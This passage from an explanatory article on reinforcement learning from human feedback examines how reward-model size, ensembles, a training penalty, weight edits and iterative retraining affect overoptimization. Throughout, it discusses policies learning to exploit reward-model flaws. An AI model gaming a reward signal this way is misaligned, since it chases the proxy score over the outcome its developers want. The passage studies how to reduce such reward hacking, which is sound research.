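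Models of similar size can differ as much as models of very different sizes. The two 8B models start from closely related Llama models, but one scores 12 points higher than the other. On RM-Bench, the 0.6B Skywork-V2 model beats all three models with 7B or 8B parameters. The Skywork-V2 developers focused on collecting and filtering comparisons at scale, which probably explains much of these differences.

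Size does help within InternLM2, the only family that appears twice. The 20B model scores about ten points higher than the 1.8B model on the first benchmark and three points higher on RM-Bench. Wang's LLM judges also improved with size within each family, but differed widely between families.

In these benchmarks, a reward model judges existing responses, and no policy searches for its weak points. A model that resists the 13 flaws in the test might still have another weakness that reinforcement learning would find. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges illustrate that higher accuracy on a fixed set of responses doesn't ensure a better policy.

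### Making small reward models harder to exploit

If size mattered only as a route to accuracy, other improvements should be able to replace it. Researchers have tried several.

Ensembles are the best-tested option. Coste and colleagues raised final gold reward by up to about 75% with an ensemble of five copies of a 44M-parameter proxy. The ensemble has 220 million parameters in total, about a sixth as many as the largest proxy in their study. However, an ensemble removes only the errors its members don't share, and members trained on the same comparisons will share some. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

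Another approach is to change how the reward model trains, as Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) do in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. A reward model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and its final layer multiplies this by a fixed list of weights to produce the score. The size of the score therefore depends on the size of the hidden state as well as its direction. Ordinary training can keep lowering the training loss by making hidden states larger and more uneven, and they argue that this makes scores unreliable on unfamiliar text.

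A standard reward model agreed less with the gold model on unfamiliar text. On new prompts, its rankings had a correlation of 0.705 with the gold model's when the responses came from the same language models as its training data, and 0.587 when they came from other language models.

Their fix adds a term to the training penalty:

λ × (average score in the batch)²

Here λ sets the strength of the term, and a batch is the group of comparisons the model processes in one update. The term pulls the average score toward zero. Hong and colleagues say it also penalizes each extreme score, but the formula doesn't quite do that, since a very high score and a very low one in the same batch cancel out. In their measurements, hidden states still became more uniform with the term, and the reward models agreed with the gold model more often.

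The change also helped in reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5B policy against two 3B reward models, one standard and one with the added term. The gold reward stalled in the second half of training with the standard model but kept rising with the other.

A repeat of the comparison with 8B reward models bears directly on the equal-loss hypothesis. The standard and modified reward models were trained on the same data and had almost the same overall accuracy on RM-Bench, 70.1% and 70.2%. But the modified one was better on hard pairs (52.1% against 47.8%) and worse on easy ones (85.0% against 88.4%). The policy trained with the modified model wrote responses 39% shorter than the other policy's and, after a correction for length, won slightly more comparisons against a reference model (9.0% against 8.4%).

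Two reward models with the same size, data and average accuracy produced noticeably different policies. According to Hong and colleagues, RM-Bench's creators found that accuracy on the hard pairs went with better policies, while accuracy on the easy pairs barely predicted policy quality. The comparison does not cleanly refute the equal-loss hypothesis, because accuracy is not the same as loss and the standard reward model was another team's published version, which may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that the hypothesis holds only if the loss is measured on the kind of pair that an optimized policy will produce.

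The added term helped larger reward models more in both model families that Hong and colleagues tested. It therefore complements size more than it replaces it, and standard training may leave some of the ability of large reward models unused.

Liu and colleagues also improved reward models without retraining them. They took at most about 160 pairs in which a reward model had preferred the hacked response, found the average difference between the hidden states of the two responses, and removed that direction from the final layer's weights. The edit raised the 0.6B model's score on the full test from 67.5% to 79.7%, almost matching the unedited 20B model.

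The same edit raised the 20B model to 83.0%, so the gap between the two shrank from 12 points to three. This is the most striking case of an easy change making up for a difference in size, but the edit targeted the flaws on which each model did worst, using examples from the same benchmark. In three of the eight models, accuracy on the other flaws fell slightly. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against any of the edited reward models, so a policy might learn to exploit errors that the edit didn't fix.

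### Retraining on the policy's own responses

Developers can also collect new comparisons from the policy as it changes and train a fresh reward model on them. This attacks the cause of overoptimization directly, because the unfamiliar responses become familiar. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law to estimate what it is worth. If a developer splits a run of length d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the gold reward rises by

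βd log k

In the earlier illustration with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaked at 1.36 when d was 2.72. Covering the same distance in two rounds, with the reward model retrained between them, would add 0.94. Using a larger reward model, with β = 0.4, added 0.27 at that distance. By this estimate, retraining once raises the gold reward more than substantially enlarging the reward model does.

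The estimate is probably too generous. It assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that distances add up. It also assumes that every round restarts at the steep beginning of the curve, where Gao and colleagues trust the law least. They did not run the experiment, and they expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short.

Anthropic retrained its reward models roughly weekly for about five weeks. The 22,000 comparisons from those rounds were all about helpfulness, so the reward models got no new harmlessness data showing how the policy was responding to attacks.

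### An experiment that would separate size from accuracy

The most direct test would compare a small reward model trained on more data with a large one trained on less, with the amounts chosen so that both have the same validation loss. Based on Anthropic's formula, researchers could start with a 2.7B reward model trained on 168,000 comparisons and a 52B one trained on 42,000. They would then adjust the amounts of data until the measured losses matched, since the formula describes only helpfulness.

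Researchers would train the same policy against each reward model with reinforcement learning, continue well past the peak in gold reward, and compare the gold reward at each KL divergence. If the two curves coincide, size protects a reward model only by making it more accurate. If the 52B reward model gives a later and higher peak, size also helps in some way that validation loss doesn't measure.

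It would be worth measuring the loss separately on responses from the starting policy and from a heavily optimized policy. The 52B reward model might have the lower loss on the second set even if the two models tie on the first. That result would explain a difference in robustness without appealing to size itself, and it would give developers a way to predict robustness with less compute than a full training run.

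For harmlessness, the experiment should include a third reward model trained on better labels rather than more labels, given how much Google gained from better labels. Collecting the extra data is feasible, since going from 42,000 to 168,000 red-teaming comparisons takes about 31,500 more conversations at four comparisons each, fewer than the 38,961 attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected in 2022.
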